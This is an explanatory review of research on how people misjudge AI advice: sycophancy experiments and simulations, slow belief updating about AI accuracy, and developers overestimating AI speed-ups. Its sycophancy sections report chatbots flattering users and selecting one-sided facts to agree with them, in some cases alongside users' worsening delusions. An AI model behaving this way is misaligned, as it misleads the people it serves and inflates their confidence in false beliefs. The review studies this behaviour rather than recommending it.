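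The main results are about bias and error, not stated confidence, and bias can grow without much change in accuracy. Suppose an insurance claims handler judges 100 fraudulent and 100 honest claims and gets 63 of each right. If she then develops a bias as large as the one in the last block of the faces experiment, under a standard model of noisy judgement she would get 74 of the fraudulent claims and 51 of the honest ones right. Her total would fall only from 126 to 125. If her confidence stayed the same, her overconfidence would hardly change, but she would wrongly suspect 49 honest customers instead of 37. Similarly, in the dots experiment, the biased algorithm made people more biased, but their average error of 14.7 points was about the same as when they worked alone.

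### How agreement multiplies confidence

The network gave people back the average view of an earlier group, while a sycophantic chatbot gives each user back her own. It tends to agree with or flatter her whether or not she is right. One cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly.

Suppose half of a set of difficult claims are fraudulent. A handler tells a chatbot that she suspects one of them, and it replies with a reason for suspicion. She believes the chatbot is impartial and would be 1.5 times as likely to give such a reason for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one. Each time it agrees with her, she therefore multiplies her estimate of the odds of fraud by 1.5. But if it would have agreed either way, its replies contain no information about the claim, and the chance of fraud is still 50%.

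| Agreeing answers | Odds of fraud, as she sees them | Her confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 27 points |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% | 42 points |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% | 49 points |

Her overconfidence grows even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Her only error is assuming that the chatbot is impartial. A colleague who started by saying that the same claim looked honest would become 99% sure that it was, and one of the two would be wrong.

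Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a user picks a hypothesis h in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, given what she already knows (d₀). The chatbot then produces an example (d₁) that fits her hypothesis, and she treats it as a fair sample from the world. Averaged over many such users,

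E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

so the conversation leaves the group's average belief exactly where it was. This is because the chatbot produces each example as often as users expect to see it. Individual users still become surer of whichever hypothesis they chose, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

The handler in the table never changes position, but Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who do in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The users begin at 50% and express each opinion as often as they believe it, so someone who is 60% sure of fraud argues for honesty 40% of the time. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, as in the table. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, which is the share of replies the chatbot chooses in order to please the user.

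Half of users became 99% sure of the false answer with a fully sycophantic chatbot, compared with almost none with an impartial one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, this happened clearly more often than with an impartial chatbot. These settings also imply that about three-quarters of users with a fully sycophantic chatbot end up certain of the first opinion they express.

Requiring the chatbot to state only true facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. Suppose a claim is honest, but each fact in the file has a 40% chance of pointing to fraud. An impartial chatbot that picks a fact at random will support the handler's suspicion 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot will be able to support it 64% of the time if it can choose between two facts, and 92% if it can choose among five. A chatbot that never lies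 may therefore become more misleading as it gets access to more information.

### When the user knows

A user who knows how often a chatbot is sycophantic can discount its agreement. Suppose she suspects that a claim is fraudulent, and that 60% of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic while the rest are impartial and correct 60% of the time. The chatbot will support her suspicion 84% of the time if the claim is fraudulent and 76% of the time if it is honest. Each agreeing answer multiplies the odds of fraud by only 84/76, or about 1.1, so 12 of them raise her confidence from 50% to 77%, instead of the 99% she would reach if she treated every reply as impartial. Disagreement is much stronger evidence because a sycophantic reply would never disagree, and one contrary answer cancels about four agreeing ones.

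Real users don't know exactly how often a chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that it may be and try to estimate how often. These users were far less likely to become certain of the false answer. Their risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk began to fall because the sycophancy became easier to detect. A chatbot that stated only true facts misled these users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because its sycophancy was harder to notice.

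But informed users run only a small risk. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how their adviser works has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For Chandra and colleagues' informed users, this limit applies to their average risk across the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The "ideal Bayesians" whom sycophancy often misleads in these simulations are therefore those who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial.

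People may not discount agreement as well as these simulated users do. Chandra and colleagues cite two men who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse. Studies of ordinary users have found that some become more sceptical when they notice sycophancy, while others accept or welcome it.

A handler who doubts a chatbot's agreement can open a new conversation and present the same claim with the opposite opinion. If the chatbot agrees again, she should ignore its agreement and use only the facts it gives, preferably from both conversations.

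### Three rounds of a number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people with an adapted version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people in such tasks guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, saw a new sequence from an AI, and repeated this until they had made three guesses.

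The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and its instructions differed between groups. All the sequences in the table were meant to follow the true rule, except those in the second row, which GPT-5.1 chose itself.

| Sequences from the AI | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
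| Contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Came from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 can show that the guess is too narrow, because it fits the true rule but not the guess. A sequence such as 8, 10, 12 fits both, so it cannot reveal the error. Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Telling it to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent did not further reduce the share who found the rule, which was 11.8% in that group. The choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the praise.

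Overconfidence clearly grew when the AI fitted its sequences to people's guesses. Participants in that group who ended with a wrong answer had become 10.5 points more confident in it. The result for ordinary GPT-5.1 is less certain. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, but accuracy could have risen by up to 5.9 points if nobody had the right rule at the start. Average overconfidence might therefore not have grown, even if many individuals became more confident in a wrong guess.

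The study took about five minutes and used a single puzzle with little at stake. It shows that confidence in one answer can grow over a conversation, but a handler's confidence across hundreds of separate claims might not grow in the same way.

### Stronger opinions after one conversation

Sycophancy can also affect opinions that people already hold. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political issues such as gun control and abortion. Some chatbots had instructions to validate people's views, and others to challenge them. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

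*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme by 2.7 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.0 points. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme. In the third experiment, the researchers separated factual support from mere validation and found that one-sided facts were the main cause of the more extreme views. People enjoyed the validation and regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

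These changes do not directly measure overconfidence, because questions about gun control have no agreed right answer against which to check someone's certainty. The paper's title also refers to a different finding, that people were more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI left them more convinced that they were in the right in a personal conflict. In one analysis in the 2025 preprint of the same title, this conviction rose by about 1.1 points on the rating scale, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point.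 The comparison was with a less sycophantic AI, and the difference could partly reflect that AI making people doubt themselves, so it does not show how much surer people became than they would have been without any AI.

### Why a sycophantic chatbot can still moderate people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without AI, and its results point the other way. Each of 1,510 American adults made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money between savings and shares. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had instructions to imitate an ordinary consumer chatbot.

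The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbots to push people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic did less to bring people together, but it did not push them apart.

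A biased list of arguments can make someone less confident if they had thought of only one side. Suppose a handler knows four facts that suggest fraud and none that suggest honesty. If she starts at even odds and each fact shifts them by a factor of 1.5, she is about 84% sure of fraud. A chatbot then lists six facts that suggest fraud, including her four, and four that suggest honesty. The list favors her view, but if she counts each fact once, her confidence falls to about 69%.

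In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbots could also help with the task itself, for instance by explaining how to calculate a tax bill. The AI could help much less in the number game, where its sequences were the only new evidence. If they all fitted a participant's guess, they gave no reason to doubt it.

On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. The two figures are on different scales, so comparing them does not show whether overconfidence rose or fell. But because accuracy also rose, a rise in confidence after talking to a sycophantic chatbot can be at least partly justified.

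### Current models and longer use

How far these effects apply to ordinary use depends on how sycophantic chatbots are. For their simulations, Chandra and colleagues took a rough estimate of the sycophancy rate, 50% to 70%, from a study by Fanous and colleagues. Iyer explains that the study found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of its tests of older ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, but also counted cases in which the AI changed its answer to agree with a user who was right. Batista and Griffiths report that the AI moved from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The harm in real conversations may therefore be smaller than a simulation with 60% sycophancy suggests.

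Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. The comparison covers only first replies, however, and a chatbot might become more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

The commercial pressure to make chatbots agreeable may also have limits. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to like agreement up to a point that existing chatbots may already have reached.

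There is much less evidence about prolonged use. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Without similar logs from people who did not develop delusions, the logs cannot show how much this flattery contributed to the delusions.

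Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly than on those who used it less. This is mildly reassuring, but people choose how often to use AI, so it does not show what frequent use does to them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week experiment. The studies compared an AI that supported people's views with a neutral one, but they examined how people approach close relationships, not whether confidence outgrew accuracy. Testing that would require following users for weeks and regularly recording their confidence on questions with known answers.

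## Slow updating when feedback does arrive

When people see the outcome of every decision, they can check how good an AI is, and their overconfidence in it should shrink. How fast it shrinks depends on how far they move their beliefs after each outcome. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured these belief changes under nearly ideal conditions, giving 240 American adults prompt and complete feedback.

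Participants did three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the task order varied. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Before each task and after every round, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right.

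### How far an outcome should move a belief

To judge whether people moved far enough, Biswas and colleagues needed a benchmark. They used a standard application of Bayes' rule, the Beta-Bernoulli model, which assumes that the AI has a fixed but unknown accuracy:

posterior = (S·p + successes)/(S + trials)

Here p is the person's belief before the task, and S is the weight she gives it, measured in imagined past trials. If S is 10, she treats that belief as if it came from watching the AI ten times.

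Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. They calculated S from the difference between the two answers, which equals 1/(S + 1) under the formula. For example, a claims handler has an S of about 10 if she is 90% confident in her AI and would go up to 91% after a correct recommendation and down to 82% after a wrong one. The benchmark therefore allows for stubbornness, because if someone says that one outcome would hardly change her mind, she has a high S and the formula predicts only a small change.

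Even by this standard, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied from their own answers (a slope of 0.52). Psychologists have described such conservative updating since the 1960s. The 0.52 estimate excludes many people whose answers to the two questions made no sense, for instance because they expected a correct answer to lower their belief. Including more of them gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. Careless answers would tend to lower the slope, so people may have been somewhat less conservative than these figures suggest.

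Suppose the handler starts at 90% with an S of 10, and the AI then gets six recommendations right and four wrong. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to (9 + 6)/20, or 75%. If she moves half as far, it falls to 82.5%. If the AI's true accuracy is 60%, her overconfidence in it has dropped from 30 points to 22.5, while the full update would have reduced it to 15.

She may have moved only half as far because she takes half of each Bayesian step, or because she counts each outcome as a third of an outcome. Both habits bring her to 82.5% after ten recommendations, but they lead to different estimates after that.

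| Recommendations seen | Bayes' rule | Counts each outcome as a third | Takes half of each Bayesian step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 61% | 75% |

Someone who undercounts the outcomes she sees still gets close to the truth eventually, but someone who only ever moves halfway from her initial belief to what the evidence supports keeps half of her original error permanently. Ten rounds per task are too few to tell which habit people have, so the experiment shows that they learned slowly but not whether they would ever have finished learning.

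The extra 7.5 points of confidence in the AI would increase reliance only modestly. Participants let the AI answer more often when they believed it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own answers. The researchers estimate that someone who would otherwise let the AI answer half the time would do so about 53% of the time with the extra confidence. They measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so even this small difference may have other causes.

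### From one task to the next

People also kept some of their belief about the AI when the task changed. For every 10 points higher their belief was at the end of one task, it was about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The handler's extra 7.5 points would therefore raise her starting belief in the next task by about 2 to 3 points.

Temperament may explain part of this pattern. Someone who thinks well of technology will be confident in the AI at the end of one task and at the start of the next, whatever happened in between. People with a greater general tendency to trust automation started out more confident in the AI, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale of that tendency. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank from 3 or 4 points to 0.4, and that remainder could be due to chance.

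That comparison probably understates the carry-over, because each person changed tasks only twice. Someone who happens to begin the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to end it high too. Their belief at the start of the third task will probably be less extreme, so it seems to have fallen after rising.

The varied order of the tasks gives better evidence, because temperament did not determine which task came first. For every 10 points more accurate the AI was in the previous task, people started the next one 0.9 points more confident. Someone who did trip planning after the picture questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, would start about 5 points more confident than someone who did it after grammar, where the AI was right 30% of the time. Experience with one task therefore seems to affect expectations of another, but only slightly.

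Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since all three tasks used the same AI, and a person who knows little about it can reasonably take good work on one task as a sign of general quality. The inference happened to be wrong in this experiment because an AI that had done very well on pictures was bound to do worse on whichever task came next. The handler faces a similar risk if her AI summarises claims well and she expects it to be as good at spotting fraud.

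### Sliders that did not move

An average update half the size Bayes' rule requires could mean that everyone moved half as far as they should, or that some updates were full-sized and others did not happen. In a reanalysis published in August 2026, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of belief reports did not change and another 9% changed by less than 5 points. The slope was 0.494 across all reports and 0.949 among those that changed, which is close to what Bayes' rule requires.

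People can change their belief without moving the slider, so slow updating can look like ignoring some outcomes and responding correctly to others. Suppose each of four outcomes in a row should lower the handler's confidence by 2 points but lowers it by only 1. If she adjusts the slider only when it is 2 points away from her actual confidence, she will leave it alone after the first and third outcomes and lower it by 2 points after the second and fourth. Half of her reports will show no change and the other half will match Bayes' rule exactly, although her belief has moved at half the proper rate throughout.

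This explanation fits the finding that people were more likely to move the slider when an outcome surprised them more. It also fits how often they moved it, which was about 37% of the time in the first three rounds and about 29% to 33% later. Under the benchmark, later outcomes should matter less. With an S of 10, an equally surprising outcome has just over half as much effect in the tenth round as in the first, so more of the later changes would be too small to bother reporting. Tiredness or people making up their minds early could also produce this decline.

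Rounding can't fully explain the behavior of some participants, though. People who never moved the slider in any of the 30 rounds had an average error of 29.5 points in their stated belief about the AI from start to finish. Everyone else began with almost the same error, 30.5 points, but reduced it to 21.1 by the end. The feedback was equally surprising to both groups, so the people who never moved the slider had just as much reason to change their answers. If their beliefs did change, they changed by a lot without the slider showing it.

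These errors include both underconfidence and overconfidence. Someone who put the AI's accuracy at 90% in every task would be off by 60 points on grammar, 30 on trips and zero on pictures, an average of 30. Someone who put it at 30% in every task would have the same average error. The never-movers therefore show that errors can persist even when feedback comes promptly, but not how many of those errors were overconfidence.

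AI literacy, enjoyment of effortful thinking, general trust in automation and self-confidence did not predict whose reported beliefs would stay flat during a task. The best predictor was how the same person behaved in the other two tasks. When "no change" best described a person's ratings in both of those tasks, it also best described the third 82% of the time, compared with 11% when it described neither. Keeping the slider still is partly a personal habit, but it could reflect either beliefs that don't change or the way a person fills in forms.

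### Why the models cannot sort people into types

The reanalysis also fitted a range of mathematical rules to each person's ten reports in a task, to try to identify how individuals learn. In the main comparison, a rule with no change fitted best in 35.5% of 656 cases. A rule that allowed different responses to the AI's successes and failures came second, with 26.1%. The full Bayesian benchmark fitted best in fewer than 1%.

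These figures are not reliable estimates of the shares of different types of learner in the population, because the method often misidentifies the rule a person follows. Biswas and colleagues tested it on simulated participants who each followed a known rule. It correctly identified the no-change rule 60% of the time, the rule on which people move only when Bayes' rule calls for a big enough change 48% of the time, and the rule with unequal responses 40% of the time. For the other four rules, including the one that undercounts every outcome, it was right only 4% to 16% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

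After ten recommendations, the handler's two possible habits, undercounting outcomes and taking half-steps, both bring her to 82.5%, and any small irregularity in her reports would hide the earlier differences between them. The method also favours the simpler rule when two fit about equally well, which makes it more likely to select the no-change rule. An employer could not use ten reports to decide which of its staff are slow learners and which just round their answers. Telling the two habits apart would take a much longer series, since the gap between them is 9 points after 100 recommendations and 14 after 1,000.

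### Unequal responses to success and failure

Slow learning at least takes people towards the truth. If they respond more strongly to an AI's successes than to its failures, or the reverse, they can end up in the wrong place even with unlimited feedback. In the rule that came second in the reanalysis, each outcome moves belief by a fraction α of the surprise:

new belief = old belief + α(outcome − old belief)

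The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α has one value for successes and another for failures. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the ratio of the two α values determines where belief settles on average.

| Response | Where belief settles | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | None |
| Successes count double | 75% | 15 points too high |
| Failures count double | 43% | 17 points too low |

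A handler who starts with an accurate belief of 60% but gives successes double weight will become 15 points overconfident in the AI, even though she sees every outcome promptly. No amount of further feedback of the same kind will reverse this.

Another rule in the comparison has a similar effect: a person discounts evidence against what she already believes. If she thinks the AI is usually right, she might treat each failure as ambiguous and count it as half a success. An AI that is right 60% of the time would then appear to be right 80% of the time, and her confidence would climb towards that figure. This rule fitted best in about 5% of cases.

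Unequal weighting of successes and failures is hard to detect, because even a perfectly rational person changes her confidence by different amounts after each. At 90% confidence with an S of 10, the handler should raise her confidence by about 1 point after a success and lower it by about 8 after a failure. She learns less from the success because she expected it, so a sharp fall in confidence after an error is not necessarily an overreaction.

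The reanalysis allowed for this by comparing equally surprising outcomes, and found that people were still somewhat less likely to move the slider when the AI had been right. This suggests failures counted for more, which would lead to distrust rather than overconfidence. It would also fit earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people lost a great deal of trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors. But people already near the top of the scale have little room to move up, and coarse use of the slider could also explain the difference. The unequal rule's second place is weak evidence that a quarter of people learn this way, because the method recovers that rule less than half the time. It also doesn't show whether most of them give more weight to failures or to successes.

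### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people learn slowly from one outcome at a time, an employer could simply tell them how accurate the AI is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the effect of such information in an experiment from July 2026. (DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means whatever produces the AI's recommendations.)

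In each of 160 rounds, 377 people looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the chance that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. They never learned anyone's true age. Half learned at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and saw more detailed accuracy figures with every recommendation. The other half got no information about its accuracy.

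| | Told the AI's accuracy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when later estimating its accuracy | 13.8 points | 18.4 points |
| Estimates left unchanged after the AI's recommendation | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Final judgements that were right | 66.3% | 66.1% |

People who received the information remembered more accurately how good the AI was, but they used its recommendations in much the same way as people who didn't receive it. Participants were right about 62% of the time on their own, and the AI helped both groups a little. Following it every time would have made them right 76% of the time.

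One likely reason is that the figure added little to what people already assumed. People who did not see it guessed on average that the AI was right 67% of the time, and those who did see it said 68%, even though the number they had read was higher. An accuracy figure did affect reliance in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, but for some workers that figure was only 50%. Accuracy figures may help mainly when they contradict what people expect.

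People may also have used a rule that ignores the AI's accuracy, in which case even knowing it exactly would not change their estimates. Kovach and colleagues found that a very simple rule of this kind described average behaviour well. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees with it and otherwise move it part of the way towards 50%. The rule captured about 91% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule.

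Such a rule adjusts confidence too little in some cases and too much in others. When participants estimated a 50% to 60% chance that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, they lowered their estimate by about 8 points. Bayes' rule would call for a drop of about 32 points from an estimate of 55%, if the participant's errors and the AI's were independent. But participants who were almost certain, at 98% on average, dropped to 78% when the AI disagreed, while the same calculation would leave them above 90%. If they were initially overconfident, the larger drop was an improvement.

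Participants' errors were slightly correlated with the AI's, which reduces the shortfall in the first case. Participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of photographs. Given their accuracy, they would have agreed on about 56% if their errors were unrelated. Some of the AI's advice therefore repeated what participants had already seen, so they were right to give it less weight.

Participants in this experiment reported their confidence about each face, whereas Biswas and colleagues, in the experiment with three tasks, asked about the AI's accuracy. Many of the unchanged estimates were reasonable, because the AI had confirmed something the participant was already sure of. In those cases, people typically spent another two seconds before submitting the same answer. They may have considered the recommendation in that time, but they also had to close a pop-up message, so the delay is weak evidence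 that they did. Because participants saw no outcomes, the results concern how people use a summary of the AI's record and cannot show how quickly they would have learned from the record itself.

### Slow updating and the size of the error

Conservative updating prolongs overconfidence but cannot increase it by itself. The benchmark is a weighted average of a person's initial belief and the AI's observed success rate. Someone who updates too little gives the initial belief too much weight, so her new estimate falls between that belief and what the evidence supports. If the handler starts at 90% and the evidence points to 60%, she may stay near 90% for a long time, but slow updating will never take her above it.

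Slow updating protects her when the evidence is misleading. Suppose she correctly believes that her AI is right 60% of the time, again with an S of 10, and nine of its next ten recommendations happen to be right. Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 75%, while updating at half the rate raises it to only 67.5%. The hiring panel whose confidence rose without justification from 50% to 65% after 100 recruits would have reached only 57.5% at half the rate.

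The gap can still widen if the AI gets worse. Suppose the handler has watched it make 200 recommendations, 90% of them right, and its accuracy then drops to 60%. The drop alone makes her 30 points overconfident, however she learns, and her long experience with the AI now slows her adjustment. If she applies the benchmark to her whole record, with an opening belief of 90% and an S of 10, she will still be at 80% after another 100 recommendations. If she updates half as fast, she will be at 85%. If outcomes also arrive a year late, she will not begin to adjust until about a year after the change.

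Slow updating also prolongs undue distrust. Suppose a new colleague starts out 30% confident in an AI that is right 90% of the time, with an S of 10, and sees it get nine of the first ten recommendations right. She should now be 60% confident in it, but if she updates at half the Bayesian rate, she reaches only 45%. She still thinks the AI is wrong more often than right, and if she acts on that belief, she will reject much correct advice. Feedback could correct both her distrust and her colleague's overconfidence, but both people will need more of it than they would if they updated by Bayes' rule.

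## Experienced users who misjudge what AI does to their work

A claims handler who sees every outcome promptly can learn how often the AI is right, but not how much it helps her. If she finishes a file in ten minutes with the AI, she can't see whether it would have taken her eight minutes or fifteen without it. Handling another thousand files with the AI won't solve this, because she still won't see how she would have done on them alone. She has to guess, and if she underestimates the speed or quality of her unaided work, she will overestimate what the AI does for her.

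An experienced user who misjudges AI's effect on her work, such as how many minutes it saves, is making a different mistake from overconfidence, which is a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. But like overconfidence without feedback, her mistake can persist because nothing in her daily work contradicts it.

### Sixteen programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment they ran at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers, who each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they already worked on. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

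They completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
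| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 43 percentage points before the study and 39 points after it, so the error barely shrank. They thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down, even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual task times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

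Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believes that AI cuts his time by 20% will conclude that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. He attributes the 119 minutes to a hard task, so he doesn't count them against the AI.

No programmer in the study could have corrected his misjudgment by comparing his own times with and without AI, because each had only about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and task times vary a great deal. Even with all 246 tasks, the margin of error for AI's effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. With a sixteenth of the data and equally variable tasks, one programmer's range would run from about a third less time to more than double.

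Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for quicker work, though the trial didn't test this.

The slowdown was measured among programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' experience with their projects and the projects' size both contributed to the slowdown, and they consider their results consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The programmers reported their own working times, although the researchers could check many of these against the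 recordings. Most importantly, the 19% figure is for tools from early 2025 and is not a reliable guide to later ones.

### The programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and that the 47 new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

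METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks he was assigned by coin toss to do without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

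Withholding tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour unaided, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her two hours in ten, or 20%. If she withholds three of the four tasks where it helps, the saving on the remaining seven is only 7%.

The first trial had this problem too, to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If many others did the same, the trial missed some of the tasks where AI might have helped most.

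METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates are likely too low. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives METR's overall estimate as a speed-up of about 6%. The reanalysis reaches 20%, but only under assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers that its author deliberately chose to favour AI.

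The follow-up therefore can't show whether programmers still overestimate AI. METR reports that some claimed very large speed-ups, and with newer tools some of them may be right. Yet the people most certain of the benefit are the least willing to do the work that would test it. They miss evidence that could correct them, just as the hiring panel never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

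### Forty-eight seconds of imagined savings

Programming tasks are long and varied, so a person could easily lose track of time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take a minute or two, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Their three studies had 2,691 participants in total, and the AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o.

In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks and could ask the chatbot for help. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks, said they would prefer to use AI on 33%. For the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%, respectively.

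Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. However, the second group stated a preference instead of predicting their own behaviour, and the study did not compare what the same person said and did. The chatbot was also directly below the answer box, which may have led people to use it who would not have opened one themselves.

The second study gives stronger evidence of misjudgement. One group of 600 people predicted how long tasks would take and, on a seven-point scale, how much mental effort they would need. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot.

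| | Predicted time | Actual time | Predicted effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save them about 48 seconds more than it did, and the 7.5 seconds it did save could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 49 seconds, even though 41% of prompts were copied from the instructions.

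The missing comparison does not fully explain these errors. People knew roughly how long they would take unaided but misjudged their time with AI, which any chatbot user could observe. They may overlook the time spent typing and reading because they think of the AI's answer as the whole task. When judging effort, they instead misjudged the unaided work, which they imagined to be harder than it was.

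AI may also have helped people avoid mistakes. The researchers discarded wrong or careless answers before comparing times, removing 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI. Someone who used AI to avoid a mistake could reasonably have accepted a few extra seconds.

### A loop seen for one turn

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overrate its speed, so they use it more. Their third study tested part of this loop with 592 people. Some participants first had to do two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available.

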